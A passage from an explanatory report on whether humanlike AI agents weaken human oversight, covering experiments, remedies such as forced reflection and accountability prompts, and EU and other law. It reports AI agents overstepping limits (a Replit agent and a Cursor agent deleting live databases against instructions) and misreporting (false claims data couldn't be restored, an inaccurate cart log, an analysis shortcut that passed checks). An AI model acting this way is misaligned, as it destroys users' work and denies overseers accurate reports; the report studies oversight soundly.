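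Salerno and colleagues describe two studies that come a little closer to showing how review changes with who seems to have done the work. In one, project teams accepted code changes written with AI faster than changes by people alone, and left fewer comments on them. In the other, an eye-tracking experiment, developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but didn't review it more thoroughly overall. Both studies compare AI with people, so neither shows whether giving the AI a name affects review.

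### Explanations that need no humanlike machine

In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi draw on other people's research to give several reasons why people supervise agents badly. They report no new measurements.

The first reason is the volume of material an agent produces. Its plans, reasoning, commands and results are often spread over several components, and the person has to keep all of this in mind while also pursuing the task the agent was supposed to help with. The agent also produces this material faster than anyone can review it. Repeated requests for approval then make approving a habit rather than a decision.

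The remaining reason, loss of practice, takes longer to appear. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described what she called an irony of automation: the more a machine does, the less practice its operator gets, and the less able the operator is to take over when the machine fails. Mitchell and colleagues apply this to AI agents and sum it up as "oversight degrades the overseer". Their evidence includes an observational study of doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After the doctors had got used to working with AI, they found a growth of the relevant kind in 22.4% of examinations done without it, down from 28.4%. The study had no randomly chosen comparison group, so something else that changed in the meantime may explain the drop.

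All of these explanations would apply equally to a machine without a face, name or job title, such as one called "the invoice-matching tool". They also predict failures as large as those in the records, whereas the effects of humanlike design in experiments have mostly been small or absent.

Still, the two kinds of explanation partly overlap. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people preferred and trusted chatbots that agreed with them, and mistook fluency for accuracy. Agreeableness and fluency are partly humanlike qualities. Mitchell and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop in which developers train an agent on users' approvals, tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, and the agent learns to write smooth summaries. A humanlike style could then be a result of poor oversight as well as a cause.

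Each explanation predicts a different pattern, which the right records could reveal.

| Explanation | When people should miss more errors | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | When each item is longer or has more parts | Giving each reviewer less to read |
| Speed | When the agent's actions arrive faster | Making the agent wait |
| Repeated approvals | Later in a session, after many harmless requests | Fewer requests, or a break |
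| Loss of skill | After months of use, including when people work unaided | Regular practice without the agent |
| Humanlike design | With the humanlike version, when everything else is equal | A plain name and an impersonal style |

Comparing existing products can't establish whether anthropomorphic design weakens operators' sense of responsibility. Claude has a person's first name, Copilot has a job title and Codex has neither, but these agents also differ in what they can do, how often they ask permission and who uses them. Any of these differences could affect approval rates.

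A software firm could test the effect of anthropomorphic design fairly easily by giving its agent a human name and first-person speech for a randomly chosen half of its users. It would occasionally insert a harmless imitation of a dangerous request and record which users refused it. The test would have to run for months, because the design may matter more when users are tired. A user may read her third request of the day whatever the agent is called, but by her sixtieth she may be relying on a general impression of the agent, which a name could influence.

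An experiment would need a large but realistic number of people. Suppose people refuse 13.6% of dangerous requests from the plain agent, as in Anthropic's test, and a humanlike version lowers this to 11%. With one such request per person, the experiment would need about 2,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. That is more than most university laboratories could recruit, but a tiny fraction of a popular agent's users.

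### "Kevin made a mistake"

No one has run that test yet, so the most vivid evidence for the effect of a name is anecdotal. One manager told Wiles and colleagues about an AI agent at work called Kevin. Krass reports that when something goes wrong, people there say "Kevin made a mistake" and ask why Kevin made it. The researchers object that responsibility belongs with the people who deployed the agent.

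The remark is about attributed blame, and it fits the written scenarios in which people blamed the machine more when it had a name or a personality. It doesn't show whether anyone at the firm checks Kevin's work less. Office workers have long said that "the computer" lost a booking without thinking that the computer would be held accountable. Asking why Kevin made a mistake could even start a useful investigation, if staff then ask who was supposed to catch it. To learn more, a researcher would need Kevin's error rate, the share of errors that staff caught, and the same figures from before Kevin had a name.

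### Agents that apologise

In two well-known incidents, an AI agent produced text accepting blame. In one, in July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the business community SaaStr, was building an app with an agent from the software company Replit. The agent deleted a live database although Lemkin had told it not to change anything. When asked about this afterwards, it produced a message calling the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part". The full headline of Nolan (2025), *An AI-powered coding tool wiped out a software company's database*, quotes those words. *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze*, from Tom's Hardware, quotes a version of the agent's text that also includes the word "panicked".

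The agent's claim that it "panicked" makes it sound like a nervous employee, but doesn't explain how software that was supposed to leave the database alone was able to delete it. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, gave a more useful account. He called the deletion "unacceptable" and said the company had begun to separate the databases that customers experiment on from the ones they actually use, NDTV reports. The agent's other statements were also unreliable. According to Lemkin, it told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he could.

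A similar incident happened at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. On 24 April 2026, the coding agent Cursor, running on an Anthropic model, deleted the company's main database and its backups in nine seconds. When the founder, Jer Crane, asked why, the agent's reply included "I violated every principle I was given", which Live Science used as a headline. The company has since recovered the data, according to *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026).

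The agent's confession shaped the headlines more than the search for causes, and at least in two accounts, it didn't stop people from looking for responsible humans. The Deep Dive's *An AI Coding Agent Deleted a Startup's Entire Database in 9 Seconds* reports that Crane blamed a series of failures in the AI tools, the design of the cloud service and the handling of passwords and access keys. Freedom of the Press Foundation's *Wipe your own code now with agentic AI* points to the human decision to give the agent access to the live system.

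Neither incident can show that humanlike design weakened anyone's oversight. The apologies came after the damage, so they can't have caused it. The agent's friendly manner in the days before may have made Lemkin less watchful, but he had given it explicit instructions, and testing the idea would require repeating his project with a terse agent. Famous incidents are also a biased sample. Most will involve humanlike agents, because a script that deletes a database rarely makes the news unless it then writes a confession. Nobody knows how many similar agents caused no trouble in the same months.

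### When the operator takes the blame

Talk about Kevin moves blame from people to a machine. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" describes the reverse, where the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to protect the driver.

One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed on its way from Rio de Janeiro to Paris in June 2009. Ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors, and the autopilot switched off. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had hardly practised. One of them pulled the nose up, the aircraft lost lift, and all 228 people on board died. Elish argues that later accounts focused on the pilots' errors and gave too little weight to the automation, which had taken away their practice and then handed them control at the worst moment. Bainbridge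 had described this problem in 1983.

The death of Elaine Herzberg is a less clear-cut example. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in self-driving mode hit and killed her as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, was supposed to watch the road and take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board concluded that she had been looking at her phone, and that an attentive driver would probably have had time to react. Vasquez had more control than the pilots did.

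But the investigators also found that the car had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact and never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had set the car's built-in emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving, and had cut the staff in each test car from two to one. The board listed Uber's failure to guard against automation complacency among the causes. Prosecutors decided in 2019 they had no basis for charging the company. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020, and in 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

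The car was an ordinary-looking Volvo, so Vasquez's inattention shows that people can stop watching a dangerous machine even when it has no human features. Her prosecution also shows how much felt responsibility and accountability can differ, since she was legally accountable whatever she had felt while the car was driving.

In a Canadian case, a company tried to shift responsibility onto its chatbot. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that he could apply for the discount after buying his ticket. Air Canada's policy didn't allow this, and the airline refused to pay. Before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, it argued that it was not liable for what the chatbot had told him. In February 2024 the tribunal called this "a remarkable submission", held the airline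 responsible for everything on its website, and ordered it to pay Moffatt about 812 Canadian dollars.

Treating the chatbot as a member of staff wouldn't have helped Air Canada much, because employers are normally responsible for what their staff tell customers. Likewise, if Heath Ledger told a supplier that the firm would pay $84,000, the firm could hardly use the agent's job title as a defense. The ruling is less useful as evidence about oversight, because no employee had the job of checking the chatbot's answers before they reached Moffatt.

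## Interface designs tested for keeping the operator responsible

To avoid losing another $36,000, the firm can change how the agent Heath Ledger looks and talks, or how the manager checks its work. Changing the agent helps only if its human features made her miss the error, but changing how she checks could help even if the cause was something else, such as a long run of correct packets or too little time.

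| Remedy | What changes | What it acts on |
|---|---|---|
| Functional framing | People read about the machine's function instead of a name and character | Humanlikeness |
| Rewriting | The machine's text loses "I", apologies and expressions of feeling | Humanlikeness |
| Accountability instruction | The operator learns beforehand that she must justify her decisions | Felt responsibility and checking, whatever the machine looks like |
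| Forced reflection | The operator records her own judgment before she sees the machine's | Checking |
| A real choice | The screen offers more than one action that could be right | Felt responsibility |
| Supports for attention and skill | Clearer displays, planted errors, breaks, practice without the machine | Checking |

### Describing the machine by its function

Functional framing is the easiest remedy to apply. On the payments screen, the name "Heath Ledger" and the job title would become "invoice-matching tool". If the manager then sees less of a mind in the software, she should be less inclined to think a mistake is somebody else's fault.

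Onnasch and Roesler (2019), in *Anthropomorphizing Robots*, gave people either a functional or a humanlike description of the small humanoid robot Nao before a shared task. In two experiments, the description did not affect how human the robot seemed, perhaps because people could see its head and arms. The researchers then measured how willing people were to donate money to save the robot from malfunctioning, which is little evidence of whether they would check the robot's work. People were less willing to donate after the humanlike description in the first experiment, but not in the second, when the researchers explained how useful the robot was for the task.

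*Anthropomorphic framing and failure comprehensibility influence different facets of trust* (Roesler, 2023) describes an experiment closer to oversight, in which 51 people solved a puzzle with a Panda industrial robot arm. The robot pointed to the disk to move and the peg to put it on, and the person made the move. Participants had a printed solution and had to press an emergency button if the robot departed from it. Some had read that the robot was a colleague called Paul, and others that it was a tool called PR-5.

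After the robot made a mistake, trust fell from about 85 to 64 out of 100, with no reliable difference between Paul and PR-5. People rated Paul's workings as clearer (3.02 against 2.59 on a four-point scale), although both robots moved the same way. A false sense of understanding could discourage checking. But Paul didn't seem any more human than PR-5 (p = 0.73), so it's unclear why the description had this effect.

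Roesler also recruited fewer people than planned, about 25 per group, so the experiment would often miss a difference smaller than about 0.8 standard deviations. Because the procedure made sure everyone noticed the robot's one mistake, the experiment can't show whether people would have missed more of Paul's errors.

Descriptions may matter more for software than for physical robots. *A Robot by Any Other Frame* (2020) reports that framing influenced mind perception in virtual environments but not in the real world. However, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024), in *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, found that wording had little effect on trust in software and machines. They asked 954 people to choose between pairs of invented products, one described in humanlike terms and the other in technical ones. Overall, people were no more likely to trust the product with the humanlike description.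 Products described as thinking or deciding had a small advantage in the first of the two studies, where people chose them 54% to 64% of the time. But nobody used the products or had a chance to check their work.

### Rewriting the machine's words

A firm that renames its agent but keeps the chatty memos may not change much about how human the agent seems. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, a chatbot's writing style did more than its name or picture to make it seem human. The fully humanlike version seemed about 0.4 standard deviations more human than a version with the same human name and photo but a machinelike style. The difference between the fully humanlike and fully machinelike versions was no larger, so the name and photo seem to have added nothing by themselves.

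Cheng, Blodgett and colleagues (2025), in *Dehumanizing Machines*, collected ways to make a chatbot's text less humanlike. They took some from earlier papers and others from 350 people, who marked the humanlike phrases in chatbot replies and rewrote them. The edits include removing "I", stating that the system is not human, and replacing verbs such as "think" and "understand" with "process" and "retrieve". One phrase can give several impressions. "I'm sorry", for example, suggests emotion, empathy for the user and a sense of self.

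Of the 11 papers that proposed changing a system's output to make it seem less human, only five tested whether the changes had that effect. Even changes that do may not help people catch errors.

Rewriting output to make it less humanlike can also remove useful expressions of uncertainty. People in the study by Cheng and colleagues found such expressions humanlike, even a bare "Confidence: 100%". Yet *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) recommends that models express uncertainty, because users may take a plain statement as a confident one. Suppose Heath Ledger's memo had said, "I think the order was amended, but I'm not sure." An editor who removed everything humanlike might leave only "Order amended", which is worse because it omits the doubt. A better edit would remove the personality but keep the warning: "Order: $48,000. Invoice: $84,000. No amendment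 found."

Making a chatbot seem less humanlike may not make people doubt what it tells them. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, 2,400 people rated the most humanlike chatbot 0.39 points more humanlike than the least humanlike one, but the design did not affect how they rated the abilities that matter for factual accuracy. If people don't think a more humanlike chatbot is more accurate, making it less humanlike gives them no new reason to check its facts.

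*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that measured decisions as well as impressions. The 81 participants read descriptions of patients' symptoms and chose one of three diagnoses. They then heard spoken AI advice that agreed or disagreed with their choice, and chose again. The wording was the same in both voices tested, one warm, with audible breaths and hesitations, and the other flat and mechanical.

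People clearly noticed the difference between the voices, but it didn't detectably affect how they responded to the AI's advice. They changed their diagnosis in 45.7% of cases when the AI disagreed with them and in 1.2% when it agreed. The researchers did not score the diagnoses for correctness, so the experiment can't show whether either voice led people to accept more bad advice. The results suggest that replacing a humanlike voice with a mechanical one won't by itself make people more independent.

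No experiment appears to have shown that operators catch more errors once humanlike cues are removed. The nearest evidence is the uncertain subgroup result for managers in firms that list AI agents on the organisation chart. A direct test would take operators who miss errors when working with a humanlike agent, randomly switch some of them to a version without those cues, and measure whether they catch more errors than the rest.

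Some humanlike features may be worth keeping. *Predictive robot eyes enhance attentional guidance in cooperative human–robot interaction* reports that a robot's eyes can help direct people's attention. Removing such eyes to make a robot look less human could make the robot harder to supervise.

### Telling operators that they will answer for the result

An accountability instruction tells operators before they start that they will have to explain their decisions. The payments screen might display, "An auditor will ask you to justify a sample of today's approvals." The accountability theory predicts that the manager will then look for evidence she could show the auditor, whatever the agent is called.

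In 2000, Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested whether accountability reduces automation bias in people using an automated aid in a simulated flight task. Participants held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less of this bias. This is some of the most direct evidence that expecting to answer for a result can improve checking. But the aid had no human features, so the experiment can't show whether accountability cancels the effect of a name or a face.

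What operators have to answer for probably matters. If the manager's supervisor asks only whether she cleared forty packets by five o'clock, she is accountable for speed and might clear them without opening the purchase orders.

In earlier work by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, professional pilots who said they felt accountable for how they worked with the automation were more likely to check it against other instruments, and they made fewer errors. However, this is a correlation, and conscientious pilots may both feel more accountable and check more.

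In 2020, Manisha Natarajan and Matthew Gombolay studied humanlikeness and accountability in one experiment, a timed game in which robots advised people. The robot's behaviour and how human it seemed were the strongest predictors of whether people trusted it and followed its advice. Humanlikeness is therefore a plausible target for a remedy, but following advice is a mistake only when the advice is wrong. For the payments case, researchers would need to vary the agent's label and the warning about auditors separately to see whether the warning helps more when the agent is called an "employee".

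The instruction is easy to display, but the firm must actually carry out audits, or managers will soon learn to ignore it. It may also make managers defensive. If auditors check only the bad payments a manager approved, she can protect herself by holding good ones, and suppliers will wait longer for their money. If she has no time to open the orders, the instruction only establishes in advance that she will be blamed for mistakes.

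### Judging before seeing the machine's answer

Another remedy, called a cognitive forcing function, makes it harder for people to accept an answer without thinking. In the simplest one, the operator must record her own judgment before she can see the machine's.

In the payments case, the screen would hide the agent's memo until the manager typed in the amount on the purchase order, $48,000. It would then show the $84,000 invoice beside her entry. She could still make a mistake, but she could no longer approve the payment without opening the order.

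In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested three interface designs with 199 people, who had to choose an ingredient swap that would reduce the carbohydrates in a meal. Some people had to decide before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to ask for it, and others had to wait for it. People using these designs accepted fewer wrong suggestions than people who saw the AI's suggestion with an explanation. The study directly measured reliance on wrong advice, which most of the studies of humanlike design did not.

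The designs that reduced overreliance most were also the ones people liked least, so a company that judges its product by user satisfaction may remove them. The benefit was larger for people who enjoy effortful thinking, which is a problem because a workplace safeguard also has to work for people who would rather finish quickly.

In a newer diagnosis experiment by Röthlingshöfer and colleagues, everyone committed to an answer before seeing the AI's advice. When the AI disagreed, they still switched nearly half the time, so recording a judgment doesn't make people stick to it. It is unknown whether they were right to switch. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice first, so it can't show how much committing helped.

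Committing first can also backfire when the person and the machine make the same mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues found that agreement raised people's confidence, while disagreement barely changed it. They also describe a study in which advice that matched a pathologist's wrong estimate reinforced it. If the manager and the agent both misread the order as $84,000, the agent's agreement may make her surer of the wrong figure.

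The biggest drawback is time. If finding and typing an amount takes a minute, forty packets take forty minutes. The firm could limit the step to large payments and a random sample of small ones. With a coding agent, the developer may not be able to make a useful judgment first, because she would have to write the code herself. She could instead write down beforehand what the code must do, such as subtract refunds, and test that.

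### Keeping a real choice

The drone experiment by Faas and colleagues tested whether operators still feel responsible when software narrows their options. Its 274 participants, recruited online, each watched ten 40-second videos of a simulated delivery drone. About thirty seconds into each video, an alarm signalled a problem such as strong wind, a low battery or an approaching tree. Ten seconds later the video stopped, and the participant had up to seven seconds to choose what the drone should do.

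The screen always listed six actions: fly higher, lower, left or right, land immediately, or land at a named location. Depending on their group, people could select six, four, two or one of these, and any others were greyed out. The researchers presented this as advice from an AI system. In the first nine rounds, exactly one action would save the drone, and it was always available. In the tenth, every action led to a crash. People then rated how responsible they, the system and its developer were.

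| Actions people could select | Felt responsibility for the crash | Accuracy in the first nine rounds |
|---|---|---|
| One | Lowest | Highest |
| Two, four or six | Higher, with no reliable difference between the groups | Lower, with no reliable difference between the groups |

People with one action also decided faster, felt they knew less about why the drone had crashed, and felt less responsible for causing the crash. Judgments of the developer did not differ reliably between the groups. The results for the system are harder to interpret because the paper's abstract reports no change, but its results section reports a difference between people with one action and people with six, without making the direction clear.

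The high accuracy with one action is unsurprising because the only working button was always the correct one. Participants could still fail by rejecting it or running out of time, but skill hardly mattered. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the AI is always right and no operator is needed.

Removing four of the six actions did not reliably reduce people's felt responsibility, but removing the last alternative did. Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove bad options as long as a meaningful choice remains. They warn against "pseudo-choices", which only look like choices. For example, people could always reject every action, but doing so could not save the drone, and they rarely did it.

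In the tenth round, however, no available action could have saved the drone, so people with two, four or six actions felt more responsible for a crash they couldn't have prevented. They had made real choices in the earlier rounds and couldn't know that this one was different. Their ratings suggest that the appearance of a choice may be enough to make people feel responsible. A firm could exploit this by adding a "reject" button that a manager lacks the time or information to use. She might then feel responsible for the agent's mistakes without being any better able to stop them. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) describes a similar danger in AI advice about careers and other life decisions, where people seem to have a choice but become less able to make it well.

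*Give Me a Choice* (Faas, Bergs and colleagues, 2024), an earlier report on the same experiment, found that people with one action felt less autonomous and saw the task as less meaningful, and that both gaps grew over the rounds. A restriction that works well for an hour might therefore bore operators after a year, although reported enjoyment of the task did not differ between the groups.

Among people who had a choice, accuracy was about 5 percentage points higher for each extra point of felt autonomy on the seven-point scale. Feeling in charge may help people decide well, but succeeding may also have made people feel more in charge, since they learned after every round whether they had saved the drone.

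The conflict between felt responsibility and good outcomes becomes clearer with an AI that sometimes errs. Suppose its recommended action is right 95% of the time. An operator who can only confirm it will be right 95% of the time too. Now give her a real alternative, and suppose that she wrongly overrides 2% of the good recommendations and corrects 40% of the bad ones. Her accuracy is

0.95 × 0.98 + 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.951

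She added almost nothing to the overall score, even though she corrected two in five of the machine's errors. Whether her choice is worth having depends on how serious each kind of mistake is. In a thousand payments, she would stop 20 bad ones and wrongly hold 19 good ones. If a held payment leads to a phone call and a bad one costs $36,000, the firm should keep her choice. Such a choice might not be worth keeping if a wrong override could crash a drone that was otherwise safe.

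A firm can't judge a design by how responsible its operators feel, or by their overall accuracy alone. In the drone task, offering two actions instead of six preserved people's sense of responsibility but did not reliably improve their decisions. The only design that improved decisions left people with nothing to decide. Faas and colleagues ask whether the law should require human oversight at all in such cases.

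### Supports for attention and skill

Mitchell and colleagues propose more than a dozen further ways to help people who oversee AI agents, but test none of them. They suggest having operators commit to a judgment first and prompting them at high-stakes moments, for example by asking what evidence would change their mind. They also suggest grouping related actions so operators can review them together, and asking for approval only where a person's judgment is needed.

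Designers have begun to test clearer displays. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, studied an agent that uses a web browser for its user and lists each step it takes. In one case, the log listed three items in a shopping cart that held only two, and the user believed it.

The researchers then built a display that states the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent has made. For a payment, it might show, "Requirement: invoice equals order. Assumption: order was amended." In the final test, 12 people found errors faster with the new display, but their accuracy was not meaningfully better. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. People often defended a wrong answer by saying that the agent had followed a reasonable process. With so few people, these results are rough, but they suggest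 that users' confidence may be a poor measure of how well a display works.

Another proposal is to monitor the operator by tracking whether review times fall while approvals stay high, or by planting known errors to see whether she catches them. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) identified five patterns of behaviour linked to overreliance on chatbots, as a first step towards detecting it as it happens. To correct lapses, Mitchell and colleagues suggest that missing a planted error could trigger a break or retraining. They also warn that monitoring is workplace surveillance, that employers could use the data in performance reviews, and that people may learn to satisfy the measure without checking any better. For example, a manager could leave each packet open for thirty seconds before approving it.

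Automatic checks have stronger evidence. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked most of the dangerous commands, while human testers refused few of them. The mismatch in the payments case is even easier to catch, since a simple rule can compare $84,000 with $48,000 and stop the payment. The manager could then focus on questions a rule can't settle, such as whether the firm received the goods.

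Some proposals concern training. Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025), in *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, tried group exercises with a company, a team of researchers and a class of students. Each person studied an AI application, wrote down the risk that seemed most serious and a recommendation, and read them aloud while the others listened and took notes. The exercises were meant to develop ethical judgment and a personal sense of responsibility. The pilot studies explored whether the method was workable and did not test whether participants later caught more errors.

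Having operators sometimes do the task by hand has better support. In 1996, Raja Parasuraman, Mustapha Mouloua and Robert Molloy had people monitor an automated engine display while doing other tasks in a flight simulator. At first, everyone missed many of the automation's failures. Some people then did the engine task by hand for ten minutes before the automation resumed, and afterwards they caught more failures than people who had left it automated throughout. The manager could similarly match a few invoices herself each afternoon. Her firm would lose a little of the time the agent saves, and would still need to find out how long the benefit lasts and whether it carries over from engine gauges to invoices.

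Mitchell and colleagues also suggest regular breaks, moving people between tasks, and choosing overseers who know the work and don't gain from approving it. They would remove productivity targets that discourage scrutiny. The manager could then review thirty packets in an afternoon instead of forty, with a third more time for each.

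## What this means for human approval of AI agents

The usefulness of these remedies depends on why the firm requires the manager's approval. Her approval step can stop a bad payment, give the firm someone who can explain afterwards why the money went out, or satisfy a law that requires human oversight. A firm can achieve one of these without the others, and a weakened sense of responsibility affects each differently.

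### What an approval is supposed to supply

The manager catches errors by checking purchase orders before she approves them. If she feels less responsible and so opens fewer orders, she will catch fewer errors. But feeling responsible helps only if it makes her check better, and the students who inspected circuit boards after a robot had inspected them missed more defects while still saying they felt responsible. A firm that wants its managers to catch errors should therefore measure how many they catch.

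Answering for a payment means being able to explain it as well as accepting the blame. After the $36,000 loss, the manager may say that it was all her fault and still be unable to explain why the invoice and the order differed, because she never compared them. Accountability also suffers when people blame the machine. If her colleagues say only that Heath Ledger made a mistake, nobody asks who gave her forty packets to clear in an afternoon.

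Weakened responsibility does the least harm to legal compliance, at least on paper, because the record shows the same signature whether or not the approver read the packet. The record is therefore little evidence that the approval served its other two purposes. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) warns that a recorded human review may be poor evidence that an organisation could have detected or stopped harm.

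*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a loan-servicing agent that proposed freezing accounts. One person approved the freezes while reviewing 300 of the agent's proposals a day, which leaves 96 seconds for each in an eight-hour day. Under EU and Indian data protection law, the organisation is still accountable for the frozen accounts. The paper treats the reviewer's approvals as evidence that the oversight design failed. It proposes fixing the problem earlier, when the agent bases its plan on an attribute it has inferred.

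### What a weaker check costs

The managers' experiment gives a rough idea of how many more errors managers might miss when an AI agent has a job title. In firms with AI agents on the organisation chart, the estimates of Wiles and colleagues imply that managers caught about 39% of the errors when a tool had supposedly written the drafts and 32% when ALEX-3 had. These estimates adjust for managers' scores in the first session, so they differ slightly from the raw averages. At these rates, a manager who receives 100 faulty packets would miss 68 instead of 61, an increase of about 11%. She would also catch 18% fewer, which matches the figure that BCG publicised.

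This assumes that the subgroup result is real and carries over from a 20-minute review to everyday approvals. The estimate for that subgroup is imprecise, and across all managers the label made almost no difference.

The harm also depends on how often the agent is wrong. The table assumes that the firm approves 10,000 payments a year.

| Packets with an error | Faulty packets | Missed with a "tool" | Missed with an "AI employee" | Extra loss at $36,000 each |
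|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 610 | 680 | $2,520,000 |
| 1% | 100 | 61 | 68 | $252,000 |
| 0.1% | 10 | 6.1 | 6.8 | $25,200 |

On these figures, the label does as much damage as having the agent make 11% more errors. A firm choosing between two agents should therefore care more about a large difference in their error rates than about what it calls them.

A more accurate agent may get less careful oversight, though. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) argues that reviewers become less able to spot an AI system's mistakes as the system does more of the thinking. The firm may still miss fewer errors. If the agent's error rate halves from 1% to 0.5% and the manager stops catching any errors, the firm misses 50 a year instead of 61. The main danger is that the remaining errors may be the expensive ones. Even if the agent rarely deletes a database, one deletion can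 do more harm than hundreds of small overpayments.

A second reviewer could cancel the label's effect only by checking independently. In the experiment, half of the managers in these firms asked for another review, at a possible cost, when the drafter was presented as a tool, and about 72% did when it was presented as ALEX-3. For illustration, we can suppose that the same shares of packets go to a colleague, regardless of how many errors the manager missed.

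| What the colleague does | Errors missed with a "tool" | Errors missed with an "AI employee" |
|---|---|---|
| Starts afresh and catches 39% of the remaining errors | 49 | 49 |
| Starts afresh, but the label lowers the colleague's catch to 32% too | 49 | 52 |
| Assumes the manager has already checked, and finds nothing | 61 | 68 |

In the first case, the extra requests make up for the manager's weaker checking, although the firm pays for more of the colleague's time. In the last case, the second signature gives the firm no added protection.

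### The law in December 2026

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

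These duties don't apply yet. The law firm Cooley reports that an amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, extended the deadlines for high-risk systems. Another law firm, Paul, Weiss, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as medical devices and machinery. Matching invoices is probably not a high-risk use, so the manager's approval may only ever be required by company policy.

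Article 14 doesn't mention names, faces or job titles, but a regulator could argue that presenting a system as a colleague encourages people to rely on it too much, and so conflicts with the article's duty on automation bias. The evidence for that argument is currently weak, since the "AI employee" label had no detectable effect on managers overall. The duty may also have little effect by itself, because a provider could try to meet it with an on-screen warning, which wouldn't help people who already know they are checking too little.

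The Act requires something close to an independent second check for one use of AI, identifying people remotely from their faces or other biometric data. With some exceptions, two people must separately confirm a match before the organisation using the system acts on it.

Rules that do address humanlike AI have other aims. The AI Act requires providers to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious. A firm that openly calls Heath Ledger an AI agent would easily meet that requirement. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft measures on AI products that simulate a human personality and engage users emotionally. The draft aimed to protect users from risks such as emotional dependence, whereas the worry in the payments case is that the user will fail to protect the firm.

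Some other countries pay more attention to the reviewer's actual power. The World Economic Forum's *Why the future of AI governance depends on human judgment* (2026) reports that Malaysia's proposed right to human review would require reviewers to have both the skill and the power to reverse a machine's decision. Since March 2026, Vietnamese law has banned people from obstructing or disabling mechanisms for human oversight of AI. The Forum suggests that letting people's judgement weaken through over-reliance might therefore break the law. That reading seems too broad, because a manager who gradually stops opening purchase orders hasn't disabled anything.

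### What effective oversight requires

Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. They describe three ways to achieve this, each more demanding than the last. In a handover, a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limits of its competence. In error detection, the person spots bad output and decides whether to override it. In synergy, the person corrects the system's errors and leaves its good work alone, so the two together can do better than either separately. The manager's job is error detection, which all three groups in the managers' experiment did badly on average.

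Gaube and colleagues also argue that effective oversight often needs several layers. The manager reviews single payments in real time. Developers can look at results over weeks and redesign the system, while compliance officers enforce rules and contracts. A developer who sees mismatched amounts repeatedly getting through can fix the matching for every future invoice. A name like Heath Ledger probably has less influence at that level, where people look more at error rates than at the agent's memos, but nobody seems to have tested this.

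*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) argues that having a person in the loop is not enough. To intervene well, the person must also know what the system can and can't do, be able to see what it is doing, and have real control over it. The paper observes that agent builders tend to provide ways to intervene, such as pause buttons and approval prompts, but neglect the knowledge and observation people need to tell when to use them.

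Their fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory shows how an error can survive a check of the final result. The laboratory asked an agent to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and with it off. The agent should have calculated averages for each fly and then averaged across the group, but it used one fly's data for all of them. That fly happened to move at close to average speed, so the answer fell within the accepted range and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they went through the agent's steps.

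Reviewing agents' steps can take a long time. Passi and Singh describe a system of five agents that had to work out which two US presidents' birthplaces are farthest apart from west to east. The agents exchanged 90 messages, totaling 7,230 words. Checking this one answer would take about half an hour at an ordinary reading speed.

Passi and Singh consider an agent's explanation of its own reasoning a poor substitute for reliable records, because it can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, add that delegating to people works partly because a manager can ask a subordinate whether he understands why something matters, and correct him in conversation. Conversation is not guaranteed to correct an AI agent in the same way. Calling an agent an employee may therefore encourage a manager to supervise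 it by methods that work only on people, even if she feels fully responsible for the result.

Baum and colleagues propose doing much of the oversight before the agent acts. In their example, an agent handles dozens of items of a research leader's correspondence an hour. If she approved every reply, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, but if she only looked for patterns later, she might find a breach of confidentiality after the message had gone. So she sets rules, values and limits in advance, including conditions under which the agent must stop and ask her. Afterwards she inspects what it did and revises the rules.

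In the payments case, the firm could tell the agent to hold any invoice that exceeds its purchase order and any payment to a new supplier. The manager would then see fewer packets, each with a stated reason for her to review it. These rules would have stopped the $84,000 payment regardless of what she thought of Heath Ledger. But someone has to foresee a problem to write a rule for it, and a person could skim the monthly inspection as easily as the daily packets. The proposal is philosophical, so it needs testing before a firm relies on it to reduce errors.

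### A named owner for each agent

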